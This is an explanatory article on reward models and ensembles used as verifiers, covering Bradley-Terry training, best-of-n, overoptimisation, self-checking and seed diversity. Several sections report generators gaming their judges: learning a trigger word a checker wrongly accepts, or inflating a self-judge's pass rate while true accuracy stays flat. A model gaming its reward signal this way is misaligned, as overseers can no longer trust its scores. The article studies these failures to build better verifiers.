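# Ensembles of reward models as verifiers: combining scorers that make different mistakes

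## What reward models do when they check a generator's outputs

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number estimating how good the response is. Developers usually make one from a pretrained language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a layer that has a single output. The number can represent human preference or, on maths and coding tasks, correctness. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) covers both with one definition. In both cases, using a reward model means a person doesn't have to judge every output.

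The generator is the language model that writes the outputs. A verifier is any model, or group of models, that scores those outputs or accepts or rejects them. An ensemble of reward models is a verifier that uses a rule to combine the scores of several reward models into one. People build ensembles because a single reward model makes mistakes, and optimizing for high scores tends to exploit those mistakes.

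### Training on pairs of responses

The usual training data are pairs. A human rater sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. To get from marks to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into ratings. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, set it out, if r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, then

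P(rater prefers y₂ to y₁) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

Suppose one response scores 1.5 and another scores 0.5. The model predicts that a rater will prefer the first with probability σ(1.5 − 0.5), or about 0.73. If the rater does, the training loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, and the update is small. If the rater prefers the second, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and the gradient with respect to the score difference is about 2.7 times as large, with the opposite sign.

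The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same 73%, so adding a constant to a reward model's scores for all the responses to one prompt doesn't change the loss. The constant doesn't affect how one model ranks those responses, but it matters when someone compares scores across prompts or takes the lowest of several models' scores. Eisenstein and colleagues address this by adding a small term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

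The labels are also noisy. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) write in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that human annotators typically agree 60–75% of the time, so even a well-trained reward model has learned from a fair number of labels that another annotator would have reversed.

### Picking the best of n

In best-of-n sampling, the generator produces n candidate responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This changes no weights, but it requires n generations instead of one, and the returns diminish as n grows.

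The standard measure of how far this moves the output away from the generator's ordinary behaviour is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Take the responses that the new procedure returns, ask how many times more probable the procedure makes each of them than the generator alone did, and average the logarithm of that ratio. For best-of-n the usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

with natural logarithms, which makes the unit the nat. For n = 16 this gives 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats. Since e^1.835 is about 6.3, a response that wins a best-of-16 contest is, on a geometric average, about six times as probable as it was before the selection.

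To derive the formula, rank everything the generator might write by score, and let u be a response's position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. For a single draw, u is uniformly distributed, while for the best of n draws it has density n·u^(n−1), which is highest near 1. The KL is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density. Since the average of log u is −1/n, the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n.

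The usual formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original generator, log n − (n − 1)/n, is strictly an upper bound. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) disproved the equality that much of the earlier literature had assumed. Its counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large n gets, the true KL never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula may be badly off for multiple-choice answers, but it is fine for long free-form text. If no single response has a probability above one in a million, the paper's bound puts the error at n = 16 below 0.0005 nats.

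### Training the generator

Reinforcement learning uses the same score to change the generator itself. The generator writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimisation, PPO) adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable, over thousands of rounds. After enough of these the generator may be writing things quite unlike anything in the reward model's training data. So developers subtract a charge for drift, the KL penalty. In the form that Coste and colleagues use,

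training reward = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π is the probability that the generator now gives the response, π₀ the probability that the original gave it, and β the weight of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a response that training has made 20 times more probable pays 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3 points of score.

The penalty limits how much the generator changes. It does not correct the reward model's errors, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out, and it discourages good changes as well as bad ones.

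### Accepting or rejecting

A verifier can also accept or reject an output by comparing the score with a threshold. It can then err by accepting a wrong output or rejecting a correct one. Its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts.

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite a maths reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Whether that makes it a good verifier depends on how often the generator is correct. If half of 1,000 answers are correct, the verifier accepts 304 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, so about 3% of the accepted answers are wrong. If only 50 of the 1,000 are correct, it accepts about 30 correct answers and 19 wrong ones, so about 38% are wrong. A threshold also requires scores to mean the same thing across prompts, which training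 on pairs alone does not ensure.

Rates like these are measured on fixed sets of outputs, but once the generator trains against the verifier, the kind of error matters more than the rate. In one study in the survey, experimenters flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions, and the generator still reached 72% on a maths benchmark, compared with 76% with clean rewards. In another, on simple arithmetic tasks, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the trigger "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The generator could learn to produce the trigger, but it had no way to exploit random flips.

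### Overoptimisation

The python case is an extreme example of overoptimisation, the stage at which further search or training raises the score while true quality, which the score is meant to measure, falls. Observing this requires measuring true quality at every step, and that many human labels are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* with a synthetic design that researchers still use.

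"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" uses a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. Ninety percent of these labels were used to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the rest were held out for validation. Best-of-n or reinforcement learning was then run against a proxy, and the gold model was used only to score the results.

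The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score climbed, levelled off and then fell. For best-of-n, with d for the square root of the KL, the gain in gold score followed

gain = d(a − b·d),

which peaks at d = a/(2b). The constants a and b depend on the proxy, and b shrinks as the proxy gets larger. Gao and colleagues chose this form on data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and then tested it at n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), where the prediction held. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall but used up far more KL on the way, so a KL figure cannot compare the two methods. In their runs the KL penalty worked like stopping early: it gave no better gold score at a given distance, though they warn that this could depend on training settings. Coste and colleagues later found that for a single reward model with noisy labels a β of 0.2 did prevent overoptimisation, at a significant cost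 in final performance.

Averages over many prompts can hide erratic results on individual prompts. One prompt in the 2022 experiments was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 the proxy picked "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it picked a sentence about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it picked a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model, which stands in for human judgement, also makes mistakes, such as scoring the pothole above the sponge.

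Ordinary noise does not explain the fall in gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Then each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold score on average, so the gold score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues mostly blame the fall on responses outside the range of the training data. If longer answers were better throughout that range, for example, the proxy keeps rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out the general case for errors independent of quality. More search always helps if the errors are normally distributed. With heavy-tailed errors, where very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution, the top scores eventually carry no information about quality, and best-of-n does no better than a random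 pick. It can do worse than random if the errors are largest among bad responses.

### What later work has measured

The original experiments used GPT-3-era models. Coste and colleagues reproduced the pattern with open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and in the same work ran the first ensemble experiments under this design. They added 25% wrong labels to imitate human disagreement. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a best-of-n test, with n up to 405, that compared three reward models. The standard Bradley-Terry model gave its chosen responses the highest proxy scores of the three, but the gold model scored those responses lowest.

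More training data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and n up to 8,192, and varied the number of training comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score that any n could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that law continues to hold, a second improvement as large as the one between 600 and 300,000 would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. For the smallest proxies, a plain logarithm fits almost as well, and under that law the same improvement would take 150 million.

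The fall is uncommon, at least at small n, when responses are judged by real correctness instead of by a gold model. Gui and colleagues tested 13 public reward models on five tasks, for 65 pairings, with 32 responses to each prompt. The responses in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than the average response in only six pairings, all on the same set of Python programming problems. Some of those failures were serious. One reward model did best at n = 2, and three already did worse than a random pick at that point. Large reward models can fail too, since one of those three had 340 billion parameters and lowered correctness by 7.6 percentage points by n = 32.

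Somebody running best-of-8 on maths answers can therefore probably ignore overoptimisation. The same evidence doesn't extend to n in the thousands, because best-of-n mostly selects from the top 1/n of the scores, and a pool of 32 responses is too small to show what happens that far up. It also doesn't cover long reinforcement learning runs.

### What a member's score contains

To see what an ensemble could do about these errors it helps to take a score apart. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write the score that member j gives to a response as

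score = q + b_j + c + u_j.

Here q is the true quality. The offset b_j is the same for every response to the prompt, like the constant that Bradley-Terry training leaves free, so it cannot change which candidate has the highest average score. The shared error c is the error all members make on this response, for instance because they all overrate length, and u_j is the member's own error.

If a response has true quality 1.0, there are no offsets, the shared error is +0.8, and three members' own errors are +0.6, −0.5 and −0.1, their scores are 2.4, 1.3 and 1.7. The mean is 1.8 because the members' own errors cancel but the shared error remains in full. In general, if the errors are independent of one another, the variance of the mean's error is Var(c) + Var(u)/J, where c is the shared error, u is a member's own error and J is the number of members. Adding members shrinks only the second term.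 The shared error can't be detected from the scores alone, since a response with true quality 1.8 and no shared error would get the same three scores if the members' own errors were the same. Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, telling the two cases apart requires an anchor, meaning evidence of true quality from outside the ensemble, such as a proof checker, a test suite or human labels.

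Using several scorers can help when most of the error is in the u_j. Eisenstein and colleagues show an off-topic reply that one member of an ensemble wrongly scored as good, and in such a case the other members can pull the combined score down. A bad response has to score well with several members at once, which is much less likely if their mistakes are unrelated. If their mistakes are the same, five members are no more accurate than one and take five times the compute. Eisenstein and colleagues also show a long-winded reply that answered nothing and that every member scored as good. Search makes this problem worse, because a bad response that still has the highest average score probably got there through a large shared error.

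## Deciding whether the generator can check its own answers

The easiest verifier to build is one made from the generator, because it needs no second pretrained model. A developer can ask the generator whether its own answer is correct, fine-tune a copy of its weights into a reward model, or train a single set of weights to both write and judge answers throughout training. But the verifier may then share the generator's errors. A wrong answer usually exists because something in the generator's weights made it likely, and the verifier uses those weights or starts from them.

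### Why the same weights miss the same errors

When a model answers wrongly because it lacks some knowledge, it still lacks that knowledge when it checks the answer. *PROVE* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from brain scans, which by convention show the patient's left on the right of the image. Three of four frontier vision-language models (models that take images as well as text) placed a lesion in the right hemisphere when it was on the patient's left. Asking the same model again gave the same answer, so a detector that looks for disagreement between repeated answers missed the error.

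In other cases the model has the knowledge and accepts the error anyway. A language model writes an answer because it gives those words a high probability, and the words are still probable when the same model reads them back. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested how well such probabilities flag wrong answers. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, scoring answers by the generator's own uncertainty gave an average AUROC of 0.59. Scoring them by how improbable a second model rated them gave 0.73. For one generator, OLMo-7B, the two figures were 0.50 and 0.90.

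This doesn't hold everywhere. On trivia questions with a supporting text, scoring Llama-3-8B's answers by its own probabilities reached 0.885, versus 0.772 using Qwen-7B's probabilities. A model's own probabilities can flag its uncertain answers but don't help with confident errors. All the models in these tests had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows how strongly seeing an answer can influence a model that is checking it. The generator, Qwen3-4B, had to answer grade-school maths problems tersely, without working them out, and got about 20% right. Zhou trained it on its own verdicts, then had the same model check the resulting answers, with instructions to recompute each one and reject it if uncertain. The judge accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers, even though it solves 93% of these problems by itself. When it had to write down its own answer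 before comparing, with the generator's answer still in view, it accepted 1.2%.

Hiding the answer helps much less when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open-weight vision-language models answer questions about medical images and then check their answers. The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers on average. When they solved the same questions again without seeing those wrong answers, 79.0% of the new answers repeated the error or were compatible with it. So a blind second attempt is a quick way to tell the two causes apart. If it mostly gives different answers, a better checking procedure may be enough. If it repeats the errors, the verifier needs information that the generator doesn't have.

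Models also favour their own output. Earlier studies cited by Jin and colleagues documented this in language models that judge text, and their own experiment measures it. Each of the six models judged wrong answers from all six, with the source of each answer hidden. After statistical adjustment for how lenient each verifier was and how hard each generator's errors were to spot, the odds of accepting an error were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the verifier had made the error itself. A verifier that accepts 60% of comparable errors by other models would therefore accept 78% of its own at the low end of that range and 93% at the high end.

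A ratio above 1 does not necessarily mean that the model prefers its own style. The gaps in knowledge and the habits that produce a model's errors would both push the ratio above 1 even without such a preference. The cause hardly matters to somebody choosing a verifier, because the errors get through either way.

If the generator and the judge share trainable weights, every update that changes what the generator writes also changes how the judge scores. Training the generator can therefore unintentionally make the judge less accurate, a problem that doesn't arise when the weights are fixed.

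### Verifier gain

To decide whether any of this rules out self-checking, it helps to have a measure of what a verifier is worth to a particular generator. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, propose one. Suppose a system keeps drawing answers until the verifier accepts one. The share of accepted answers that are correct is the verifier's precision, and verifier gain is precision minus the generator's own accuracy (Lu and colleagues call the generator the solver):

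gain = a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·f) − a,

where a is the share of the generator's answers that are correct, t is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and f is its false acceptance rate.

Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time and a verifier accepts 90% of its right answers. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 54 of the 60 right ones. If it also accepts 30% of the 40 wrong ones, or 12, then 54 of the 66 accepted answers are right. Precision is 82%, a gain of 22 points over the generator alone. If it instead accepts 70% of the wrong ones, or 28, precision is 54 out of 82, or 66%, and the gain is only 6 points. The difference comes entirely from the false acceptance rate, which is higher when the generator and verifier share weights.

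A little algebra puts the same formula in a more useful form:

gain = a(1 − a)(t − f) / (a·t + (1 − a)·f).

The gain is positive whenever the verifier accepts right answers even slightly more often than wrong ones. Its size also depends on how often the generator is already right. The better verifier in the example gains 22 points for a generator that is right 60% of the time, but only 6 points for one that is right 90% of the time.

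Verifier gain is an upper limit on the improvement from resampling. If a generator is 60% accurate because it always solves 60 of 100 problems and never solves the other 40, resampling won't solve any of those 40. The verifier can then help only by leaving some of them unanswered. Lu and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice on 144 generator-verifier pairs, allowing up to ten attempts at each problem. Predicted gains tracked actual gains, and did so more closely with ten attempts than with three.

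### Checking oneself, relatives and strangers

Lu and colleagues ran the largest comparison of self-checking with checking by other models. It covers 37 open-weight models from seven families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and nine benchmarks that range from Sudoku and matrix multiplication to competition maths and factual knowledge. A program can check the answer to every problem. Most of the verifier comparisons use the 21 models that had further training after pretraining. Each verifier reasoned before calling an answer correct or incorrect, and it judged its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from other families.

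Self-checking produced the smallest gains, checking answers from the same family somewhat larger ones, and checking answers from other families the largest. Better solvers did not gain more from self-checking. More accurate models accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, and slightly fewer from other families. Training for reasoning had a similar effect. In the two Qwen families, where base models were available for comparison, it made models accept more of their own wrong answers and gain less from self-checking, but it increased the gain from checking other families' answers.

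To see whether similarity explains the pattern, Lu and colleagues embedded the solutions of 12 of the models with a text-embedding model and measured the similarity of two models as the average cosine between their solutions to the same problems. The more alike the generator and verifier were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted, both in the 24 pairs within families and in the 108 pairs across them. Gain fell significantly with similarity across families, but gains within families were too small to show a clear trend. The result is a correlation, but it gives a reason to prefer a verifier that solves problems differently from the generator.

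The comparison probably overstates the case against self-checking, because the three settings use different generators. A strong model's own answers are usually right, so checking can improve them only a little. When it checks models from other families, those models are weaker on average and make more mistakes, perhaps more obvious ones.

Errors differ a good deal in how hard they are to catch. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a maths benchmark of 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians graded all 1,860 steps, and then each of the three models graded them too. Gemini and GPT-5 both caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's trouble with its own work may be due to subtler errors rather than self-preference. All three models found errors most easily in the solutions of Claude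 Sonnet 4, the weakest solver. Gemini did show some sign of favouring its own correct steps, accepting 92.9% of them and 85.1% of GPT-5's. GPT-5's acceptance rate depended less on which model had written the solution.

### When training the generator changes the judge

The experiments so far hold the judge's weights fixed while it checks. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, tested what happens when those weights change. Their main subject was Scale-RAE, an image model in which one network both produces images and answers questions about them. The reward was the strength of the network's "Yes" to the question of whether an image matched its prompt. The network judged the image's internal representation, before any conversion to pixels. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring images more likely.

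Chen and Pan ran this training in two versions, each five times with different random seeds. In the first, a shared judge scored images using the current weights, including any changes from training. In the second, a frozen judge used the original weights while the generator kept learning with the same capacity. In both versions, they prevented training from directly adjusting the judge to give higher scores, so the shared judge could change only as a side effect of changes to the generator. They tracked quality with three outside image scorers built on human preferences, which they did not use in training.

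In both versions the model's reward to itself rose while the outside scores fell. Chen and Pan call this self-verifier capture. Two benchmarks that test whether images follow their prompts, GenEval and DPG-Bench, also went down:

| Measure | Frozen judge | Shared judge |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval (49.5 before training) | −7.6 points | −9.4 points |
| DPG-Bench (76.9 before training) | −3.0 points | −3.9 points |
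| Judge's AUC on a fixed set of image pairs | 0.812, unchanged | 0.812 to 0.630 |

The last row measures the damage to the judge alone. Before training, Chen and Pan prepared pairs of good and bad images for the same prompts, then had the judge score the same pairs at every checkpoint. AUC, also called AUROC, is here the chance that the judge ranks the good image above the bad one. The frozen judge ranked about 19% of the pairs in the wrong order throughout, while the shared judge's error rate rose from 19% to 37%. The gap between self-assigned reward and outside scores was also wider in all five shared runs than in any frozen run.

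Still, most of the loss in image quality also occurred with a frozen judge. GenEval fell about four fifths as much as it did with a shared judge, because the generator found images that the original judge wrongly scored highly. These images were intact but got details of the prompt wrong. In one, a cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer, and in another a white truck had become a van. As a control, Chen and Pan rewarded the network for how well it could restore a noisy version of its own image. GenEval then fell by only 0.3 points with a frozen judge and 0.2 with a shared one, so a self-computed reward alone doesn't cause the failure.

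Freezing also leaves the judge out of date. The rank correlation between the frozen judge's ratings of the generator's current images and those of the outside scorers was 0.76 at the start, but fell to 0.18 as the generator changed. Chen and Pan then tried refreshing the judge over five rounds of 2,000 training steps. Between rounds, they updated it on current images and froze it again, but it had labelled those images itself, so they gave it no new information about where it was wrong. Agreement recovered each time and then decayed, and its peak fell every round, from 0.50 in the first to 0.19 in the last.

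A compromise, in which the judge followed the generator for 250 steps and then stayed fixed, removed 89% of the effect of sharing, but the generator still exploited the judge. A second image model, Show-o2, still lost 3.6 points on GenEval and 2.9 on DPG-Bench with this setup. Of the remedies Chen and Pan tried, only scores from outside the model turned the losses into gains.

### The nearest evidence from language models

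These results concern images, and the comparison of shared and frozen judges covers just one image model. The closest experiments on language models each reproduce part of that comparison.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) trained a small Gemma model to argue about moral dilemmas. The model wrote eight arguments for each prompt and compared them in pairs, and the judging weights changed with every training step. Before and after training, the model also judged 15,000 pairs of arguments with human quality ratings, each in both orders. On the pairs where both versions of the judge gave a consistent verdict, the judge picked the humans' choice 82.4% of the time before training and 82.2% after. But the share of pairs with no consistent verdict, mostly because the verdict depended on the order, rose from 33.5% to 47.3%.

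The shared judge also changed in a language model, though more mildly than on images. It became less decisive, but was not measurably less accurate when it was decisive. Training was short, at two passes over 780 prompts. The generator got slightly worse at matching fables to their morals, from 56.5% to 53.4%, but De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had no run with a frozen judge, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the drift harmed the generator.

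Zhou's maths experiment covers the other part, in which the generator exploits a judge that does not change. After the generator trained on its own verdicts for two rounds, the judge's pass rate had risen from 72% to 94%, while real accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou then had the original, untrained judge score wrong answers from before and after training, and it accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. Because this judge's weights were fixed, the increase came from changes in the answers. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the later wrong answers. When Zhou rewarded exact matches with the known answers instead of the judge's approval, the inflation disappeared, which suggests that training on the judge's verdicts caused it.

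A generator that is rarely wrong has little room to exploit its own judge, because the pass rate can exceed true accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. When Zhou let the models reason at length, their accuracy was 76–88% before training, and the pass rate exceeded accuracy by only 9 to 13 points afterward. With a Gemma model as both generator and judge, exploitation appeared in only three of five runs.

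Training also does not have to make a judge worse. *J-Zero* (2026) describes updating a judge alongside the generator so that it keeps up with the generator's latest answers. The judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, a test for reward models, rose from 92.6% to 94.0%, and on the hard pairs from 85.1% to 89.9%. That judge was being trained to judge, whereas the judge's weights in the image experiment were updated only to improve the generator, which is the arrangement to avoid.

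### Where self-checking is good enough

Self-checking brings only small gains because strong models already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". They found them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% from the DeepSeek family, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. A separate check gave some benefit to the two older families and almost none to the newer two. Keyword counts are crude evidence of real checking, but they fit the explanation that a second pass by the same model adds little when the first has already done most of the checking the model can do.

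The value of checking also depends on the task. Filling in a hard Sudoku can take a great deal of search, while checking a completed grid only requires looking at each row, column and box. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from verification on Sudoku, logical satisfiability and maths than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. Matrix multiplication was an exception among the maths tasks, because the models had no such shortcut for checking it. But self-checking gained little on any of the tasks, so an easy check is a stronger reason to use some verifier than to use the generator as that verifier.

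Pandit and colleagues offer a more hopeful comparison. On most problems, each model graded a larger share of its own solution's steps correctly than it had written correctly. They take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But a judge can match the solving rate without checking anything. If it marks every step as correct, it agrees with the human graders on exactly the steps that are correct. Beating the solving rate therefore shows only that the judge caught more errors than it raised false alarms, and it could still have missed most of the errors.

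A weak check can be better than none, since any verifier that is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one has a positive gain. It can also serve as a training signal. *Grad2Reward* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with itself as judge performed nearly as well as the same model trained with judges of 7 to 30 billion parameters, on four benchmarks of medical, scientific and research questions.

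Better questions also help a model check its own answers. The detector in *PROVE* asks the same model several kinds of question. It may rephrase the original question, offer a plausible wrong alternative, or ask for a description of the image without mentioning the answer. Over 8,048 test cases it reached an AUROC of 0.821, against 0.662 for the best existing method, though it needed labelled examples to set the weight of each check. Jin and colleagues had the model state what visible detail would distinguish its answer from a rival answer, then look for that detail with both answers hidden. This cut false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the answer.

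It seems unwise to feed plain self-verdicts back to the generator and expect it to correct its errors. When Jin and colleagues did this for five rounds, the models corrected between 1.5% and 5.9% of their initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset. Between 67% and 96% ended up both wrong and accepted.

### Testing it on one's own models

All of these figures depend on the models and the task, and most come from models that a prompt turned into judges. A reward model fine-tuned from the generator's weights has also learned from labelled comparisons, which may have removed some of the blind spots. The grid that Jin and colleagues used answers the question for any particular case, and it is cheap to copy:

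1. Collect problems with known answers from the intended use, and have the generator and at least one unrelated model solve them.
2. Grade the answers against the known ones. Keep at least 200 wrong answers from each generator, and a similar number of right ones.
3. Have every candidate verifier judge every answer in a fresh context, with the same prompt and no sign of who wrote it. For a reward model, set a threshold at which it accepts, say, 90% of the right answers.
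4. Record the false acceptance rate for each pairing of generator and verifier.

With 200 wrong answers, a measured rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. If two verifiers differ by less than that, the difference is weak evidence that one is better.

To pick a verifier, compare the candidates on the answers of the generator that will actually be in use, and put their acceptance rates into the formula for verifier gain. It isn't necessary to know why one is better. But if the aim is to find out whether shared weights are the problem, the rate at which a model accepts its own errors isn't enough, as the olympiad proofs showed. Suppose model A accepts 80% of its own wrong answers and 60% of model B's. Here are two results that B might give (the numbers are invented):

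| Verifier | Accepts of A's errors | Accepts of B's errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% |
| B, if A's errors are just subtler | 70% | 48% |
| B, if each model favours its own errors | 50% | 55% |

To measure the own-error effect, we convert each rate p to odds, p/(1 − p). We then multiply the odds for the two cases of self-checking, divide by the product of the odds for the two cases of checking the other model, and take the square root. If B accepts 70% of A's errors and 48% of its own, the result is √[(4 × 0.92)/(1.5 × 2.33)], or about 1.03, so there is practically no own-error effect. If B accepts 50% of A's errors and 55% of its own, the result is √[(4 × 1.22)/(1.5 × 1)], or about 1.8. With more than two models, we can estimate the effect using a logistic regression with one term for each verifier, one for each generator and one for cases where they are the same.

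Two additional checks are worth doing and take little extra work. Having the generator solve the failed problems again, without seeing its first answer, shows whether a different procedure could help or whether the generator lacks the knowledge. If the judge's weights will change during training, somebody should also set aside a few hundred labelled pairs before training and rescore them at every checkpoint, as Chen and Pan did. A falling score on those pairs is a reason to stop using that judge, even if the training reward is still rising.

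## Choosing reward models that make different mistakes

A verifier from outside the generator's family usually catches more of the generator's errors, but any single reward model also makes errors that search can find. Adding reward models to an ensemble helps only with errors that the members don't all share. Two members can differ in fine-tuning seed, preference data, pretraining seed, model family, or type of checker. Differences later in this list usually mean that two members have less training in common, so they are likely to share fewer errors.

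### Fine-tuning seeds and preference data

The simplest way to add a second member to an ensemble is to fine-tune the same pretrained model again with a new random seed. The seed sets the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples, while all the other weights start out identical. Members made this way can differ on close calls, where small differences in training decide which response scores higher. They share any errors that come from the pretrained weights or the human labels, because these are the same for every member. In some designs the members share even more. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* uses a single network with a separate output layer for each member.

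Training each member on a different random half of the preference comparisons makes their mistakes differ a little more, because a mislabelled pair then affects only some of them. But random halves contain the same kinds of mistakes in about the same proportions. If hurried raters favour long answers, every half will contain that bias and every member will overrate length. Members could differ on that error only if their comparisons came from different raters, or from raters with different instructions.

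Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, reported an early negative result for varying both seeds and training data. They made several copies of one pretrained language model, gave each copy a new random output layer, and trained each on its own random half of the comparisons. They then selected the next pairs of summaries to train on by picking those on which the ensemble's members disagreed most. After 4,096 comparisons, the ensemble was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen pairs.

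To test whether the members' disagreement was uninformative, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels from a known model, so they could calculate the ensemble's error on every pair. The rank correlation between disagreement and error never exceeded 0.36. It rose modestly with more members and with larger models, but training on different halves of the data made no significant difference. They suspected that the correlation was weak because the members shared a pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs little data because it stays close to the pretrained weights, but this also keeps the members alike.

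A weak link between disagreement and error is bad news for any rule that penalises disagreement. It doesn't rule out a benefit from averaging.

### Pretraining seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues tested this suspicion by repeating the pretraining. They trained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), using a different seed each time. The seed determined the initial weights and, because training stopped before one full pass through the corpus, which part of the corpus the model saw. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model with five different seeds, giving 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a dialogue, and summarising news articles without adding false claims.

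Changing only the pretraining seed changes which features a reward model learns, so models with different seeds can differ in the errors that depend on those features. They still share the errors that come from their common architecture, corpus and preference labels.

The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data similar to their training data. The 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% on pairs of Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their validation accuracy gave no reason to expect them to behave very differently.

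Reward models from different pretraining runs did behave differently on outputs that search had selected. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its picks an average score of 2.88, against 0.67 for an ordinary summary. Reward models from the same pretraining run gave those picks 2.63, and models from other runs gave them 2.35. The picker's score was therefore 0.53 above the scores from other runs but only 0.25 above those from its own run, a gap less than half as large. At 220 million parameters, the same-run gap was about a quarter as large as the gap with other runs. Given the same 16 summaries, two 3-billion-parameter models picked the same one 40% of the time if they came from different runs and 57% if they came from the same run.

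Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models and averaged their scores. They selected outputs by best-of-64 for summaries and best-of-32 for dialogue. The table shows win rates, the share of prompts on which a larger reward model scored the selected output higher than an ordinary one.

| Task and size of each member | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
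|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220M | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit summaries, 770M | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, 220M | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue, 770M | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue, 3B | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining seeds performed best in every comparison, but ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds also beat a single model. For the largest dialogue models, varying the fine-tuning seed provided most of the gain.

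The evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the members, so it could share their errors and make them look better than they were. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for the largest members by prompting PaLM 2, a general language model, to choose the better output. Single models were again significantly worse on both tasks. The advantage of pretraining seeds over fine-tuning seeds was significant for summaries but not for dialogue.

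Reinforcement learning gave a similar ordering with more variation. On Reddit summaries with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.01), generators trained against 770-million-parameter reward models received an average evaluator score of 1.43 with a single model, 1.56 with five models from different fine-tuning seeds and 2.04 with five from different pretraining seeds. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the scores were 1.73, 2.36 and 2.37, so the two kinds of ensemble scored almost the same. With the smallest reward models, even an ensemble of five pretraining seeds did not prevent overoptimisation.

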